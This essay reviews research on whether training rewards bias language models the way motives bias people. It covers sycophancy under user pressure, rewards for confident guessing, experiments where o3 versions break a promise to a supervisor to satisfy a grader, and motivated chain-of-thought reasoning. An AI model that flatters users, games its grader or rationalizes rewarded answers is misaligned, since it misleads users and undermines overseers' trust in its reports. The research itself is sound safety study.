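Post-training rewards some answers more than others, and the reward doesn't always depend on whether the answer is true. In people, motivated cognition requires a stake in the conclusion, some control over what to consider, and a need to justify the belief. Whether training rewards work like human wishes depends on whether AI meets these requirements too.

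Unlike many people, a model does not risk losing friends if it changes its mind about gun control. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran four studies of politically motivated reasoning on models that were not assigned a persona, and the models did not show the human pattern. But training may never have rewarded the models for taking a side on those questions, so a fairer test is to look at behavior that training does reward.

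### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, in the factual sense, means going along with a user's false belief. The usual explanation comes from a 2023 finding by Mrinank Sharma and others that human raters, and models that predict human ratings, preferred responses that affirmed the user. Raters can train a model to agree with false beliefs even if they don't prefer falsehoods. Suppose a rater compares an answer that corrects a mistaken user with one that agrees. The rater checks the facts in 30 percent of comparisons and always picks the correction in those cases. In the rest, the rater picks the correction only 20 percent of the time. The correction wins 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44 percent of comparisons, so training makes agreement more likely.

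Training for a pleasant manner can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The training raised error rates by 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief and by 6.8 points on the original questions without one, so much of the increase was a general loss of accuracy.

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average when the user simply stated it as an opinion. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

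Current models still give in under pressure. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight models toward unjustified conclusions in 390 conversations. The user might, for example, insist without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Another model judged the transcripts and found sycophancy in 26.2 percent of Grok 4.6's, 27.4 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 64.4 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position when the user merely insisted, and 94 percent of all failures came after the first reply. These rates probably overstate everyday sycophancy, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed.

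In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it. The newer models were no more one-sided than the older ones.

### Seeking approval or trusting too much

A model could agree with a user because training taught it to please them, or because it treats the user's opinion as stronger evidence than it is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

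An unsupported claim was more persuasive to the models when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But a claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, changed their answers far more often than the user's did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

The researchers also varied the audience: the prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. By contrast, an employee who flatters the boss would presumably be franker in an anonymous survey.

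Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models update on the user's claim as they would on other information, but give it too much weight. Bayes' theorem shows what a reasonable weight might be. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in the first of two answers, and a user who is right 70 percent of the time on such questions independently favors the second:

odds for the first answer = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9

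The model should still be about 79 percent confident in its original answer. It should switch only if the user is right more than 90 percent of the time.

The audience test doesn't rule out approval as the origin of the habit. A person who grew up in a polite family may say "thank you" to a ticket machine, and a model could likewise keep agreeing when nobody it was trained to please is watching. The models were also told in both prompts that the score depended only on factual correctness, so they had little reason to flatter anyone.

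If sycophancy is a kind of overtrust, reducing it could make models stubborn. On questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78 percent. When a credible source made the suggestion, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98 percent of the time but Opus 5 only 27 percent, so Opus 5 resisted good advice as well as bad.

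### Guessing when unsure

A reward can also favor confidence without favoring any particular answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and others, points out that most popular evaluations give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each one correctly:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing | Score from saying "I don't know" |
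|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −60 | 0 |

If developers use the first rule as a training reward, or choose between models by their scores on such tests, they favor models that guess. A penalty of more than a quarter of a point would make it better to abstain on these questions.

Rewarding abstention also works. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55.2 percent of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. If the training didn't change which answers it knew, it would have been right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it declined, so it must have had usable information about its own uncertainty that didn't show in its earlier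 answers.

However, the reward alone can't explain this result. A model that maximized it would never answer, since "I don't know" always earned the full reward. Something else in the training must have kept the model answering, perhaps a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

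Training that rewards guessing does not closely resemble motivated cognition. The people in Kunda's experiments wanted a particular conclusion to be true, while this reward encourages the model to give an answer without favoring any particular one. The model is more like a student who answers every question on an exam with no penalty for mistakes, which is sensible under the rules and needn't involve any false belief.

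### Choosing what the grader rewards

A model has something closer to a stake if its behavior depends on what it believes will earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

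Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of synthetic documents, much as Slocum and colleagues had done to implant false facts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

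The table shows how often the copies broke the promise. The last column compares the two rates by their log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers assigned that belief, so the test resembles the experiment in which Klein and Kunda told people whether a quiz player would be their partner or their opponent.

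The same trend appeared in coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

An earlier design had failed because it described only one party's preference. When a model read that European law favored a certain style, it inferred that the company's leaders must favor it too. Giving the parties opposite preferences solved this problem, and the researchers then correctly identified whose preferences each of three specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b had learned to satisfy.

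The late version of o3 already broke its promise about as often before it read any documents. It apparently finished the task by default, and documents describing a grader who rewarded honesty had the larger effect. That is awkward for developers, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended partly on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

None of these versions of o3 was the released model, and the result may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in a replication on the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

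### How a habit spreads without a reward of its own

Developers don't have to reward a trait directly for it to become common. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how selection changes a trait's average. For a simple kind of training in which each type of response becomes more common in proportion to its reward, it reads:

change in the trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

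Suppose 10 percent of a model's solutions begin by considering how the grader will test them. These solutions succeed 60 percent of the time, and the rest succeed 50 percent of the time. After one round of training, the share with the trait rises to 0.06 / 0.51, or 11.8 percent. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 81 percent after 20 rounds. The arithmetic is the same if the trait tends to accompany good solutions but doesn't help produce them.

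*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this with a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but a trait that correlated with quality still became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. Sycophancy could spread the same way, through its correlation with high ratings, without any model pursuing approval.

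Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others from four organizations, presents a more general framework that splits the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. In the example above, if each of the 20 rounds uses a different kind of task, a habit that helps with only one kind rises from 10 to 11.8 percent, while one that helps with all of them still reaches 81 percent. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

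This is a reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers train models on more kinds of task, but it depends on the assumption that working out what the grader rewards helps across tasks. If trying to do the task well earns reward just as reliably, that habit also helps across tasks, and variety gives reward-seeking no advantage over it.

### Reasoning toward a rewarded answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) looked for motivated reasoning in a model's chain of thought. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to favor one kind of response, such as recommending risky options over safe ones. They then told it to reason through written principles that called for the opposite.

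As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often. In its reasoning, it increasingly misinterpreted them or played down whatever counted against the trained response. One version, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism. Another model rated how genuine the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and by this measure motivated reasoning increased in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples and came within a point of the model's rating on 46. Motivated reasoning increased whether the training was toward risk or toward safety, so the reward determined which side the model argued for.

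The prompt may have encouraged rationalization, because it required the model to state which response it thought was correct before considering the principles. Without this requirement, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Most settings also involved recommendations, such as whether to take a smaller payment now or a larger one later, rather than facts. The experiment shows that rewards can bias a model's arguments, but not whether they can bias its beliefs about the world.

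It also only partly meets the requirements for motivated cognition. The model could choose what to emphasize, and the written principles gave it something to justify. But in Kunda's account, people give up a conclusion if they can't build a reasonable case for it, and the other cases suggest that models often need no justification. They agree with users who offer no argument, and the late version of o3 sometimes broke its promise even though it had acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning.

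### Distorted reports and distorted beliefs

When a reward leads a model to a false answer, there are two ways to read what has happened. The model may hold an accurate belief and report something else, like an employee who praises a plan they expect to fail. Or the reward may have distorted the belief itself, which is closer to the coffee drinker who honestly finds the evidence against caffeine weak. Here a belief means information that the model uses across tasks, whatever it says. The two readings make different predictions:

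| Test | If only the report is distorted | If the belief is distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the answer from the person it would please | The model gives the right answer | The model still gives the wrong answer |
| Read the model's internal activity | The false claim registers as false | The false claim registers as true |
| Set another task that depends on the claim | The model relies on the truth | The model relies on the false claim |

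Reward-seeking mostly fits the first reading. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model's reasoning included a plan to disregard the request and satisfy the grader, so it had not misunderstood what the user wanted. Such reasoning can also go unwritten. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. Confident guessing fits the first reading too, since Qwen3-8B had information about its uncertainty before training rewarded it for expressing that uncertainty.

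Sycophancy is harder to classify. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failures fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 percent. (Gemini also ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about themselves in 41.8 percent of a second set of conversations, up from 5.5 percent.) The instruction contained no facts about the disputed questions, so the models could already judge them better than their usual answers suggested. But an honest person can also judge better after a reminder to be careful, so this doesn't prove that the original answers were insincere. The audience test suggests they were sincere, because hiding the answer from the user made little difference.

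Evidence from inside the models is similarly divided. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the experiments in *When Truth Is Overridden* traced sycophancy to the late layers of the network, which override factual knowledge in favor of the user's view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that disabling certain attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. The network evidently still contains the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. That fits the idea of a distorted report, but it doesn't rule out a sincere change of belief, since a person who hears an expert contradict them can adopt the new answer sincerely and still remember the old one.

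Shapira and colleagues found evidence for such a revision in two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy, while sparing those that mattered for ordinary answers. The models then gave in to users less, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers chose the weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviors therefore rely partly on the same weights.

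A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can help decide between the two readings only if it tracks what the model represents as true. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguished cases where a model followed a misleading cue from cases where it resisted. Subtracting this pattern restored the right answer in 7 to 20 percent of the cases where the model had given in, compared with under 5 percent for a random pattern. The pattern therefore helps cause the error, but it tracks whether the model gives in rather than what the model represents as true, so it is compatible with both readings.

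Researchers could train a better probe to tell true statements from false ones in conversations where the user expresses no opinion, then apply it when a model agrees with a false claim. They would have to check that the probe wasn't just detecting what the user believes, for example by testing it on conversations where the user makes the same claim and the model disagrees. They should also give the model a task that depends on the claim, for an audience with no stake in the claim, and see which version of the facts it uses.

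Training rewards may also differ from human motives in how long the resulting error lasts. In the multiple-choice experiments, the models answered correctly when the user's claim was absent, so training had not erased what they knew. If the claim did change their beliefs, it may have done so only for that conversation. A coffee drinker who has convinced themselves that the evidence against caffeine is weak may still doubt that evidence the next morning.
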